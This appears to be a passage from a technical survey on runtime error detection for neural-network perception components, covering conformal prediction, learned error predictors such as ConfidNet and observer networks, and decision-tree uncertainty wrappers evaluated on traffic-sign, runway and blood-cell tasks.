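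The errors on separate test images stayed below the reported bound in every experiment, but the published bounds are tighter than the method allows. During threshold selection, the ImageNet supervisor made about 269 errors on roughly 14,800 accepted images. At 99.9% confidence, these counts give a bound of about 2.2%, or 2.3% with the correction for 15 attempts. The paper reports 2.0%, which corresponds to only about 95% confidence. The procedure is still sound, and later work such as *COIN* (2025) builds on the same idea, using the Clopper-Pearson bound to decide which answers of a language model to accept.

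The guarantee covers only the error rate among accepted outputs. It doesn't limit how many correct outputs the supervisor rejects, and it treats all errors as equally bad. An engineer who can quantify how bad different errors and rejections are can use those values to set the threshold instead.

### Split conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of answers, and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, present the most common version, called *split* conformal prediction, as a short algorithm:

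1. Take a trained network and n labelled calibration images that it has not seen.
2. For each image, compute a score that is high when the network is badly wrong, such as s_i = 1 − (softmax score of the true category).
3. Choose a miss rate α, sort the scores, and let q be the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new image, output every category whose softmax score is at least 1 − q.

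With n = 999 calibration images and a miss rate of 10%, the rank is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900, so q is the 900th smallest score. If q is 0.85, the set contains every category with a softmax score of at least 15%. For the sign with scores of 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%, the set contains only "50". For a blurred sign with scores of 55%, 40% and 5%, it contains "50" and "80".

The proof starts by adding the new image's score for its true category to the 999 calibration scores. If the 1,000 images are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The set contains the true category exactly when the new score is at most q. Without ties, this happens for 900 of the 1,000 ranks, so the probability is 90%.

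The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate or its softmax scores are uncalibrated. It would hold even if the score were random noise, but the sets would then be large random collections of categories. The choice between an in-component and an external estimate therefore affects the size of the sets but not their validity.

The rank in step 3 also sets a minimum number of calibration images. A miss rate of 0.1% requires at least 999. With fewer, the required rank exceeds n, and the only valid set is the one with all categories.

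### What the conformal guarantee leaves out

The 90% coverage is an average over calibration sets as well as new images. A system calibrated on a particular set of 999 images has a fixed long-run coverage near 90%, which varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

A supervisor might accept an output whenever its set has only one category, but the guarantee does not limit errors among those outputs to 10%. If 600 of 1,000 images get a single-category set, and all 100 misses fall among them, one in six accepted outputs is wrong. To limit errors among accepted outputs, an engineer needs selective risk control.

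Coverage can also be very uneven across inputs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall, but never for patients under 25. A sign reader's coverage could likewise be zero on night-time images. If these make up 5% of all images, 94.7% coverage on the rest still gives an average of 90%.

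We would prefer a 90% guarantee for this particular image, which statisticians call *conditional coverage*. Barber and colleagues restate a result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that rules it out. If a method guarantees conditional coverage for every possible data distribution, and the quantity to predict is a number, its intervals must have infinite average length at almost every input with zero probability of recurring exactly. The calibration data contain no second copy of such an input, so without further assumptions the true answer there could differ from the answers at all similar inputs.

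*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the result in a form that also applies to categories: every possible answer must be in the set with a probability of at least 1 − α. For a sign reader with 41 categories and a 10% miss rate, the set would have to contain at least 36.9 categories on average. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument, so the limit still holds in recent theory.

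Barber and colleagues show that a natural compromise, coverage within every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases, is hardly easier to guarantee. To guarantee 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases, one can require 1 − 0.05 × 0.1 = 99.5% coverage on average, and no method does much better. A guarantee becomes practical when engineers name a few groups in advance, such as night and rain, and calibrate each separately. Each group then needs enough images of its own, and failures can still be concentrated in a group that nobody named.

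Distribution shift removes even the average guarantee. Suppose the calibration images come from clear days, and in fog the true category's softmax score drops below 15% on four images in ten. Coverage in fog is then 60%, and the algorithm gives no warning. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) states that the calibration scores must be representative of those met in operation. Platt scaling, the Clopper-Pearson bound and selective risk control all depend on this condition too.

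### Widening the box around a runway

Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, applied the method to a camera-based landing aid. A detector draws a box around the runway, the system crops the image to that box, and a second stage finds the runway's corners to work out the aircraft's position. If the box cuts off part of the runway, the position estimate can become unreliable.

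Zouzou and colleagues tested two detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, on real and synthetic pictures of landing approaches. Both did very well on the standard measure, which only requires the predicted box to overlap the true one enough. When the box also had to contain the whole runway, the scores fell to around 1 out of 100.

To repair this, they measured on calibration images how far the true edge lay outside the predicted one, separately for each of the four sides. They set a miss rate of 30% for the whole box and divided it equally, which leaves 7.5% per side. Each side then moves outwards by its own conformal margin. Since the four miss rates add up to 30%, the widened box should contain the entire runway at least 70% of the time. The table shows the version that adds a fixed number of pixels:

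| Detector | Standard score | Score with full containment | Boxes containing the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 96.9 | 0.8 | |
| YOLOv5, widened | 92.7 | 56.9 | 77.1% |
| YOLOv6 | 98.1 | 1.3 | |
| YOLOv6, widened | 95.1 | 55.8 | 75.7% |

Another version made the margin proportional to the size of the box and reached 75.9% and 73.9%. All four results exceed the guaranteed 70%, which Zouzou and colleagues attribute to the cautious division among the sides. The margins were modest, averaging 7 to 12 pixels per side on boxes roughly 190 to 200 pixels across.

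In the experiment, the method worked as the theory predicts, but about a quarter of the widened boxes still cut off part of the runway. A stricter target needs more data as well as wider margins. A target miss rate of 0.1% allows 0.025% for each of the box's four sides, which requires at least 3,999 calibration images, more than the 2,315 in the whole test set. The guarantee also assumes that operating conditions match the calibration images, and it doesn't cover runways the detector misses altogether, because there is no box to widen.

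The fixed margins make each box safer to use, but because they are the same for every picture, they don't help a supervisor decide which boxes to reject.

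## External models trained to predict the component's errors

To judge each output separately, engineers can train a second model on the component's past mistakes:

1. Freeze the component, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run it on labelled examples and record e_i = 1 where it is wrong and e_i = 0 where it is right.
3. Train a second model to predict e_i.
4. In operation, run both models and pass the second one's output to the supervisor.

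The usual loss for step 3 is the cross-entropy

L = −(1/n) Σ_i [e_i ln q_i + (1 − e_i) ln(1 − q_i)]

where q_i is the second model's error probability for example i. If an output turns out to be wrong, a value of 10% costs 2.30 and a value of 80% costs 0.22. The second model can be a neural network, a decision tree or, for text, a language model. Since the component stays frozen, its accuracy cannot suffer.

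### What the second model may read

Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, sort error predictors by the information they use. Each choice has its own cost:

| What the second model reads | What this costs |
|---|---|
| The component's output only | Little, and it works on a sealed network, but two images with the same output get the same estimate |
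| The input as well | A second network that processes images, perhaps as large as the component |
| The component's activations | Access to the network's internals, and refitting whenever the component changes |
| Information the component never had | Another sensor, another pretrained model or a human expert |

All four need labelled examples, and if the component's training used up the existing labels, somebody has to pay for more.

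Gollakota and colleagues also worked out when a second model can improve on the component's own score. Suppose a network outputs a probability p that an image region contains a speed limit sign. If p is correct, the expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for p = 90%. Now suppose that half of the regions scored 90% come from daytime images, and 98% of these contain a sign. The other half come from night-time images, and 82% of these do. The score is calibrated on average, but the expected squared error is 0.026 by day and 0.154 at night. A second model that can distinguish day from night will therefore predict the error better than the network's own score does.

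They prove that, for two-category problems in general, a second model can beat the component's self-estimate only if the component is miscalibrated on some group of inputs that the second model can identify. If such a group exists, a second model can beat the self-estimate, except near p = 50%, where the squared error is about 0.25 whatever the label. Rabanser and Papernot apply the same equivalence to right-or-wrong errors.

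If an error predictor works well with the same information as the component, engineers could use what it has found to correct the component instead. A well-trained component should therefore leave little for such a predictor to find. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) partly supports this argument. It reports that most detectors that read an image classifier's activations measure how well the categories separate, which is redundant with the softmax score because the last layer has already used that information. The paper's own method therefore measures distances in the part of the activations outside their main directions of variation, and combines them with the softmax score. The argument does not apply when the error predictor has information that the component never had. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray classifier trained elsewhere but also has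 the patients' medical histories.

### ConfidNet

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) replaced the right-or-wrong target with a finer one, the softmax score that the component gives to the true category. For the reading with scores of 95.0% for "50", 4.7% for "80" and 0.2% for "30", the target is 0.95 if the true category is "50" and 0.047 if it is "80", although the highest score is 95% in both cases.

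If the true category's score is above 1/2, the output must be right, because no other category can score higher. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of categories, the output must be wrong, because some other category must score higher. Between these limits, the output can be right or wrong. With three categories, for example, a true-category score of 40% is right if the others have 35% and 25%, and wrong if one of them has 55%. Corbière and colleagues found that the true-category scores of right and wrong outputs overlapped very little in practice.

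In operation, the true category is unknown, so a small network called ConfidNet predicts that category's score. It takes the activations just before the component's final layer, passes them through five layers, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between this output and the target score. A second stage of training also adjusts a copy of the component's earlier layers. This improves the results a little, but the system must then run those layers twice. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), a longer account of the method, reports that making ConfidNet deeper did not help.

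The comparison covered the highest softmax score and the entropy of averaged dropout passes. Average precision here treats errors as the cases to find:

| Task | AUROC: softmax, dropout, ConfidNet | Average precision: softmax, dropout, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.986, 0.987, 0.988 | 0.351, 0.385, 0.459 |
| House numbers | 0.932, 0.929, 0.934 | 0.482, 0.439, 0.507 |
| Photographs, ten categories | 0.915, 0.921, 0.921 | 0.454, 0.464, 0.499 |
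| Photographs, 100 categories | 0.857, 0.861, 0.863 | 0.720, 0.726, 0.737 |
| Road scenes, pixel by pixel | 0.844, 0.846, 0.850 | 0.485, 0.494, 0.505 |

ConfidNet matched or beat the other methods in every comparison, but its AUROC was never more than 0.01 above that of plain softmax. Its gains in average precision were larger, mostly on the easy tasks, where errors are rare. The study did not include an ensemble. In the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, ConfidNet fell behind averaged dropout when the measure also counted accuracy.

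### A Dirichlet meta-model

ConfidNet uses activations from only one layer, but an unfamiliar image may produce normal activations at one layer and unusual ones at another. Shen, Bu and colleagues therefore attached small networks to several layers of a frozen image classifier (*Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model*, 2022). Each small network reduces its layer's activations to one number per category, and a final layer combines these numbers into the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution, as in an evidential network.

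The training target is the category label, so the meta-model is really a second classifier built on the first one's activations. Training maximises

average of ln π_y − λ · KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

where π_y is the probability of the true category y under the Dirichlet distribution. The meta-model trains on the component's own training images, and the reported training time was only about a minute for the ten-category photographs. To decide when to stop, Shen and colleagues blurred images, shuffled their pixels or changed their contrast, and chose the point at which the meta-model best separated altered images from clean ones.

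On unfamiliar images it did far better than the in-component estimates. These are AUROC values for a component trained on the ten-category photographs:

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax entropy | Dropout | Meta-model, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.864 | 0.756 | 1.000 |
| Classrooms | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.952 |
| Photographs of other categories | 0.875 | 0.800 | 0.981 |

The value for house numbers was 0.906 when the meta-model was attached only to the final layer, so most of the gain came from using several layers. The meta-model also scored 1.000 on corrupted photographs, but this is weaker evidence because the same three kinds of corruption were used to decide when to stop training.

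On familiar images, whether the meta-model found errors better than softmax depended on the measure. With the highest category probability as the confidence score, the meta-model had an AUROC of 0.922 on the ten-category photographs, against 0.921 for softmax, and 0.858 on the 100-category ones, against 0.868. Its average precision was higher than that of softmax on both, at 0.542 against 0.466 and 0.682 against 0.657. But this test scored the meta-model on its own classification errors, so it doesn't directly show how well a supervisor could catch the component's errors. An earlier method by Chen and colleagues, which predicts from the activations whether the component is right, had lower AUROCs than softmax in the same comparison, at 0.902 and 0.803.

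The loss also has the form that Shen criticised in the 2024 paper on evidential networks, so the meta-model's "epistemic" value is better read as a familiarity score than as a measure of missing knowledge.

### An observer beside a segmentation network

A segmentation network assigns a category, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. Besnier, Picard and Briot (2021), in *Learning Uncertainty for Safety-Oriented Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, ran a second network of the same design beside one. This *observer* reads the camera image and the component's activations, and outputs its own category probabilities for each pixel. The uncertainty is the KL divergence between the two outputs:

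u = KL(component's output ‖ observer's output)

Each pixel gets a training label c, which is +1 if the component's output is close enough to a reference and −1 otherwise. Training minimises c · u, so the observer learns to agree with the component where c is +1 and to disagree where c is −1. To disagree, the observer can predict any category other than the component's, which is easier to learn than predicting the reference itself.

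The reference can be the true label or, to save labelling, the average of 50 dropout passes. For sun glare, Besnier and colleagues painted bright ellipses onto the images and used the component's output on the clean image as the unlabelled reference. They set each threshold so that 95% of the accepted pixels were right, and compared the recall, which measures how much the system can still accept:

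| Estimator | Road images | Road images with glare |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 81.0% | 1.0% |
| Dropout, 2 passes | 85.9% | 0.0% |
| Dropout, 50 passes | 88.2% | 0.1% |
| Observer, unlabelled reference | 87.3% | 68.4% |
| Observer, true labels | 89.3% | 79.4% |

On the ordinary images, the observer nearly matched 50 dropout passes in about a twentieth of the running time. It was unlikely to do much better, since it learned only from dropout's outputs. In glare, the gap between the observer and the other methods looks very large partly because the others could barely reach 95% precision at any threshold. Precision averaged over thresholds was 0.953 for the observer trained without labels and 0.839 for 50 dropout passes.

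*Triggering Failures* (Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up study, tested which of the observer's inputs matter. Its observer predicts directly whether the component has assigned each pixel the wrong category. On road images with animals pasted in, the observer's AUROC was 0.891, which fell to 0.882 without the camera image and to 0.744 without the component's activations. A much smaller observer, modelled on ConfidNet, reached 0.853. The best version needs access to the component's activations and about as much memory and computation as the component itself.

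### Variances for a frozen regression network

Bramlage and Curio's method needs no such access. Their component estimates the distance to every point in a photograph of a room. An estimate of distance is almost never exactly right, so the second model g predicts the size of the error instead. It reads the image x and the component's output f(x), and training minimises the Gaussian loss described earlier for learned variances, with f(x) as the mean and g(x, f(x)) as the variance. Because f is frozen, a large variance can no longer slow down how it learns distances.

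They fitted the second model to about 3,000 images, a tenth of the component's training set. It had the same design as the component, and smaller versions did worse. They compared it with an ensemble of five networks that learned their own variances, and with *BayesCap* (2022), which reads only the component's outputs:

| Estimator | Rank correlation of uncertainty and error | ECE |
|---|---|---|
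| Ensemble | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| BayesCap | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Bramlage and Curio's method | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The component had trained on the same 3,000 images, which could have made its errors on them misleadingly small. The low calibration error on test images suggests that this did little harm here. The ensemble makes its own distance predictions, so it has different errors to rank, which makes the comparison with it less direct.

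Fitting the second model to more of the training set improved its calibration but lowered the rank correlation, which Bramlage and Curio found curious. So an engineer who only needs a ranking cannot assume that more data will help.

### Too few errors to learn from

A component that is right 99% of the time makes about 100 errors on 10,000 new images, and these may have dozens of causes. It may make almost no errors on its own training images. If it makes none, every e_i is zero, and the second model minimises its loss by predicting an error probability of zero for every output.

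Held-out images provide more realistic errors, but not necessarily more of them. Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet both on the component's training images and on a held-out tenth of the data:

| Task | Average precision, training images | Average precision, held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.439 | 0.342 |
| House numbers | 0.507 | 0.480 |
| Photographs, ten categories | 0.499 | 0.489 |
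| Photographs, 100 categories | 0.737 | 0.739 |
| Road scenes | 0.503 | 0.502 |

Held-out images helped only with the 100-category photographs, and only slightly. On these photographs, the component was right on 96% of its training images but 66% of the held-out ones. Of the 50,000 images in all, it got roughly 2,000 wrong in the training set and 1,700 wrong in the much smaller held-out set. On the digits, it was right more than 97% of the time on both sets, so the held-out tenth contained very few errors. Enlarging the held-out set would have left fewer images for training the component.

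ConfidNet is trained to predict the score the network gave the true category. This eases the shortage of errors to learn from, because correct outputs also carry information. For example, a true-category score of 55% indicates that an image was harder for the network than an image with a score of 99%. When the model was trained to predict only whether the output was right or wrong, average precision dropped from 0.499 to 0.480 on the ten-category photographs and from 0.505 to 0.490 on the road scenes.

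*Triggering Failures* creates errors on purpose. During the observer's training, an attack changes the pixels inside a random shape so that the component misclassifies them:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L) · Ω

The gradient ∇L gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the component's loss, ε sets the size of the change, and Ω is 1 inside the shape and 0 outside. Training the observer on images attacked this way raised its AUROC on the images with pasted animals from 0.891 to 0.909, compared with 0.901 for 50 dropout passes and 0.877 for an ensemble of three. On real street photographs with motorcycles and trains as the unfamiliar objects, the observer reached 0.828, only slightly above dropout (0.826) and the ensemble (0.823). Training the component itself on attacked images was not a good substitute because it lowered the component's pixel accuracy on the animal images from 82% to 74%.

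The scarcity of failures also makes it harder to test these models. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tries to predict which kind of failure a robot will have. In one set of tasks, the rarest kinds had only 6 to 16 failures each, even after some kinds were merged. A single failure could change the accuracy for a kind by several points, so the paper leaves that set out of its comparison. Another way to deal with the shortage is to learn only from successes. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) does this by measuring how far a medical image and its segmentation are from cases that the component handles well.

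### Errors of a kind the predictor never saw

An error predictor can recognise only errors that resemble those it was trained on. The observer's recall in glare was 68.4% when it was trained on glare. When Besnier, Picard and Briot trained it on images with random patches instead, its recall fell to 46.7%. That is still far above dropout's recall, but only slightly above the 44.7% they got by running the component on 50 randomly altered copies of each image, which needs no second network and no examples of errors.

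Bramlage and Curio's method has the same weakness. When they mirrored the room photographs, the component made large errors, but the second model underestimated them. Its AUROC for telling mirrored photographs from normal ones was 0.79, compared with 0.97 for the ensemble. The ensemble's members had not been trained on mirrored rooms either, but their predictions could still differ.

Adding blurred and recoloured images to the second model's training data markedly improved its detection of mirrored rooms, although none of the added images were mirrored. In a separate test, adding mirrored rooms raised its AUROC for detecting outdoor street scenes from about 0.6 to 0.99. Training on varied errors can therefore help a predictor detect kinds of error it has not seen, but this is not guaranteed. *Scene Uncertainty and the Wellington Posterior of Deterministic Image Classifiers* (2021) trained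 second networks to predict from one video frame how much a classifier's answers would vary across the scene. Whether given softmax scores, logits or activations, these networks fitted their training scenes but failed to generalise to new ones.

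## Uncertainty wrappers

Most of the error predictors described so far are neural networks. An engineer cannot easily see why they flag an output as likely wrong, and their estimates carry no statistical bound. The uncertainty wrapper, which set the three error bounds in the "speed limit 50" example, uses a small decision tree instead. Kläs and Sembach introduced the method at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019). The wrapper treats the component as a black box, so building one requires the component's outputs and a record of which ones were wrong, but not its weights or activations.

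### Model fit, input quality and scope

The method distinguishes three sources of uncertainty:

- *Model fit* covers the mistakes that the network makes even on good images of the kind it was built for. Engineers measure it with an ordinary test.
- *Input quality* covers the additional mistakes caused by rain, darkness, a dirty lens and the like.
- *Scope compliance* concerns use outside the intended conditions, such as a reader of German signs driving through New York.

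These categories do not correspond to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Heavy rain causes aleatoric uncertainty when it makes some signs unreadable for anyone, and epistemic uncertainty when it produces images that the network handles badly because it trained on too few like them. The wrapper counts both as input quality because a rain sensor can detect their shared cause.

### Growing the tree and bounding each leaf

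Engineers first list *quality factors* that a person can understand and the system can measure. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) mentions two ways to measure rain, a rain sensor and a neural network trained to detect it. If engineers choose the network, its mistakes can affect the wrapper's uncertainty estimates.

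They then run the component on labelled images and record the factors along with whether each output was right. A program tries different factors and thresholds and picks the split that best separates right from wrong outputs. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, use the Gini index for this, which is lower for a better split:

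G = Σ_k (n_k / n) · 2w_k(1 − w_k)

Here n_k is the number of images in group k and w_k is their error rate. If 8% of 1,000 readings are wrong, G is 0.147. Suppose splitting by rain gives 800 dry images with 4% errors and 200 wet ones with 24%. G then falls to 0.134. Splitting by time of day into two halves with 7% and 9% errors leaves G almost unchanged, so the program splits by rain. It then splits each group in the same way. Apart from the factor of 2, G is the Brier score's variance minus its resolution, so each split improves the resolution on the training images.

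Calculating the finished tree's error bounds requires a separate set of labelled images. Gerber and colleagues grew their tree on equal amounts of every kind of simulated weather, which gave them enough bad weather to find the splits. For the bounds, they sampled weather from ten years of real observations, because the mix of conditions within a leaf affects its error rate.

Engineers merge leaves that contain too few of the new images and calculate a Clopper-Pearson bound for each remaining leaf. Merging by the number of images, and not by the number of errors, avoids choosing leaves because they happened to look good. With invented counts and 99.9% confidence, a small tree might look like this:

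| Leaf | New images | Errors | Error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little rain, daylight | 6,000 | 6 | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| Little rain, dark | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| Heavy rain, sharp image | 800 | 6 | 0.75% | 2.2% |
| Heavy rain, blurred image | 200 | 20 | 10% | 18.2% |

If the network classifies a sign as "speed limit 50" in a sharp image taken in heavy rain, the image falls into the third leaf and the wrapper outputs an uncertainty of 2.2%, whatever the softmax score is. An engineer can see in the tree which two conditions led to this estimate.

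The scope check, such as the GPS check in the New York example, can raise this bound. Let s be the probability that the car is outside the scope and q the bound from the leaf. If nothing is known about errors outside the scope, the chance of error is at most

s + (1 − s) · q

This is 2.2% for a car certainly inside the boundary and 100% for one certainly outside. If the position is uncertain and s is 1%, the result is 3.2%.

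High confidence requires a lot of data. Kläs and Jöckel set the confidence at 99.99% in their illustration, and their 0.2% bound for dry weather would require about 4,600 error-free images in that leaf alone. The confidence applies to each leaf separately, so a tree with 100 leaves at 99.9% confidence each could have up to a 10% chance that at least one bound is too low.

### The 2021 comparison with an ensemble

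At SAFECOMP 2021, Jöckel and Kläs compared a wrapper with a deep ensemble and with softmax scores. The wrapper had a slightly worse Brier score, but unlike the other two, it gave readable reasons and a bound at a stated confidence level. According to Gerber and colleagues, Jöckel and Kläs also tested non-ideal conditions, such as limited training data, and found wrappers especially useful there, possibly because a network with too little training data tends to be overconfident, whereas the wrapper counts the network's errors on new images.

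A cautious estimator deliberately reports values above the observed error rates, and the Brier score counts the difference as unreliability. In the leaf with 20 errors among 200 images, reporting 18.2% instead of 10% adds 0.0067 to the leaf's score. A slightly worse Brier score is therefore partly a result of guaranteeing a bound.

The wrapper can use an in-component estimate as one of its factors, so engineers can combine the two kinds of estimate. If the tree splits on the softmax score, a sticker that lowers the score can move an image to a leaf with a higher bound, even on a dry day. The bound still comes from counted errors, so the softmax score does not need to be calibrated.

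*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the wrapper with conformal prediction and an in-component baseline. The wrapper gave the most reliable error probabilities for single answers, as expected, since conformal prediction produces sets of answers. For sets, a combination of the two methods adapted best to individual cases and came closest to equal coverage across different conditions. The group that developed the wrapper ran both comparisons.

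### Ten frames of the same sign

The original wrapper evaluates each video frame on its own. Groß and colleagues extended it to sequences. Their system takes a majority vote over the readings so far, and in a tie the most recent reading among the leading ones wins. The wrapper then estimates the chance that the voted answer is wrong. Besides the usual quality factors, its tree can use four new ones:

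- the share of readings that agree with the voted answer
- the number of frames so far
- the number of different answers so far
- the sum of the certainties (1 minus the uncertainty) of the readings that agree with the voted answer

The study used 1,307 image sequences of German traffic signs, divided into 522 for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for testing. The images came without weather data, so the study added nine simulated defects: rain, darkness, haze, natural and artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens, and motion blur. For calibration and testing, it drew the defects at random from 2.7 million realistic combinations based on weather records and street locations. Each sequence appeared in 28 versions, cut to ten frames. The tree was at most eight levels deep, every leaf had at least 200 calibration samples, and the confidence level was 99.9%.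 All images were within the intended scope, so the study had no scope check.

The network misread 7.89% of single frames. Voting reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth frame. The table compares ways of estimating the remaining uncertainty. *Overconfidence* is the part of the unreliability that comes from estimates below the observed error rate. The column for a constant estimate shows the score from using the overall error rate as the estimate for every image.

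| Answer and estimate | Brier score | Constant estimate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame, original wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.0726 | 0.000007 |
| Vote, original wrapper | 0.0498 | 0.0526 | 0.000039 |
| Vote, product of the uncertainties | 0.0490 | 0.0526 | 0.0056 |
| Vote, lowest uncertainty so far | 0.0481 | 0.0526 | 0.00018 |
| Vote, highest uncertainty so far | 0.0588 | 0.0526 | 0.0000005 |
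| Vote, time-series wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.0526 | 0.0 |

The Brier score fell from 0.0661 to 0.0356. Voting alone lowered it to 0.0498, a little over half of the total drop, and the new factors account for the rest. Most of their benefit comes from agreement between frames, which by itself lowered the score to 0.0370. Adding the summed certainties lowered it to 0.0356, and the other two factors did not improve on that.

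On single frames, the original wrapper improved the Brier score by only 9% over a constant estimate, from 0.0726 to 0.0661, so weather and lens conditions gave little information about which readings were wrong. The time-series wrapper improved on the constant estimate by 32%, but its best factor comes from the component's own answers. The result is therefore better evidence for combining external conditions with those answers than for using external conditions alone.

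The time-series wrapper gave its lowest bound, 0.72%, for 65.9% of the cases. If a supervisor accepted only these, the residual hazard would be below 0.5% of all images, compared with 5.57% without a supervisor. But it would reject the other 34.1%, where about 85% of the answers are correct, so the availability cost would be about 29% of all images.

The stated 99.9% confidence is less certain than it looks because the bound assumes independent samples, but all the calibration images came from 392 sequences, each copied 28 times with different defects. If all images from one sequence were right or wrong together, even 392 sequences without an error would only support an upper bound of about 1.7% on the error rate. The real dependence is weaker because the defects differ between copies. The wrapper showed no measurable overconfidence on the test images, though the test used the same simulated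 defects.

The wrapper also relies on a tracker to clear its memory when a new sign appears. The study used sequences that were already separated, so it did not test what happens when the tracker misses a change and the wrapper counts votes for the old sign towards the new one.

### Why the uncertainties of successive frames cannot be multiplied

Combining the frames by multiplying their uncertainties gave far more overconfident estimates than any other method in the study. If three frames each have a 10% chance of error, the product is 0.1%.

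Multiplication requires independent errors. In general, the chance that two frames are both wrong is

P(first wrong) · P(second wrong, given that the first is wrong)

and on the same approach, the second probability is usually much higher than the overall error rate. Dirt on the sign or steam on the lens affects every frame, so a network that misreads one will probably misread the next.

Suppose 10% of signs have faded paint, for which the wrapper has no factor. The network misreads 60% of the frames that show a faded sign and 1% of the others, for an overall error rate of 6.9%. With three frames per sign, all three are wrong on 0.6³ = 21.6% of the faded signs, which is about 2.2% of all signs. Multiplying the overall error rates gives 0.069³, or about 0.03%, which is too low by a factor of about 66.

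Multiplying the error probabilities of the frames also gives the wrong quantity, because the product is the chance that every frame is wrong, and a vote over three frames can fail when only two are wrong. Even if errors are independent and each frame has a 10% chance of being wrong, at least two of the three are wrong 2.8% of the time.

Taking the lowest uncertainty across frames does not require independence, but it tends to select an estimate that is too low. Taking the highest almost eliminates overconfidence, but it scored worse than a constant estimate because its values were much too high for most images.

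The Brier score alone would not have revealed multiplication's overconfidence, which was over 140 times as high as that of the original wrapper with voting. Multiplication's Brier score was slightly better (0.0490 against 0.0498).

### Counting blood cells

Jöckel and colleagues tested the method outside driving in their medical study, which used flow cytometry. A machine sends blood cells stained with fluorescent markers past a laser one by one and measures how strongly each lights up. Experts normally sort the cells by drawing lines by hand on plots of these measurements. Here, four small neural networks did the sorting instead, one each for lymphocytes (a type of white blood cell), B cells, T cells and natural killer cells, and each network had its own wrapper.

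Rain and darkness are irrelevant here, so the wrapper needed new quality factors. These were the marker values themselves, how densely other cells cluster around a cell on the plots, and whether the network gave the cell the same label as the other cells in its cluster. Adding the network's answer, either as a factor or by growing separate trees for "yes" and "no" answers, improved on the baseline.

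The best wrapper for natural killer cells used all of these and had a Brier score of 0.0043, compared with 0.0066 for a constant estimate. For B cells, the marker values and the network's answer were enough to lower the score from 0.0018 to 0.0001. This large improvement may be partly due to the task, since the experts' lines split the cells at certain marker values, as a decision tree does.

Adding up the wrappers' estimates for single cells gives a range for the number of cells of each type in the sample. For lymphocytes, the lower limit is the sum of the certainties of all cells labelled as lymphocytes. The upper limit is the number of cells with that label plus the sum of the uncertainties of all other cells. If 600 of 1,000 cells have the label with an uncertainty of 1% each, and the other 400 have an uncertainty of 2% each, the range is 594 to 608 lymphocytes.

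In most test samples, the range included the true count, and it tended to be wider where the network was further off. Three samples with doubtful counts of natural killer cells had quite different causes:

- In sample 26 the network was right, and the experts' sorting was inaccurate.
- In sample 28 the cell types overlapped on the plots, so only new blood or other markers could help.
- In sample 18 the network was wrong. The wrapper flagged the right cluster of cells, but the range was still too narrow.

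Jöckel and colleagues suggest that dependence between cells may explain the narrow range. The 2.3 million calibration cells came from only 33 people, and cells from the same blood sample tend to be misclassified together. Collecting independent cells would take an unrealistic number of blood samples. All the donors were healthy, so the bounds may not apply to patients, whose blood may look different.

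### Jumps between leaves

A decision tree gives all the images in a leaf the same uncertainty estimate, so a tiny change in one factor can change the estimate abruptly. Gerber and colleagues show this with a wrapper for pedestrian detection, whose estimate is 16% at a distance of 11.450 m and 43% at 11.451 m. Both can be correct as averages over their leaves, but the real error rate surely does not jump at that point. A supervisor with a threshold of 30% would switch between accepting and rejecting as the measured distance fluctuated by a millimetre.

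Gerber and colleagues tried to smooth the jumps. A *random forest* averages many trees grown on different samples of the data. A *fuzzy* tree sends an image down several branches with different weights and averages the leaves it reaches. In one of their examples, an image reaches three leaves with uncertainties of 38%, 8% and 24%, weighted 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so its overall uncertainty is 27%. A *soft* tree works similarly but uses an S-shaped curve to set the weights.

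They tested these methods on about 400,000 simulated images, on which the detector was wrong 28% of the time:

| Method | Brier score | Variance minus resolution | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 0.122 | 0.121 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.006 | 0.113 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 | 0.013 | 0.123 |
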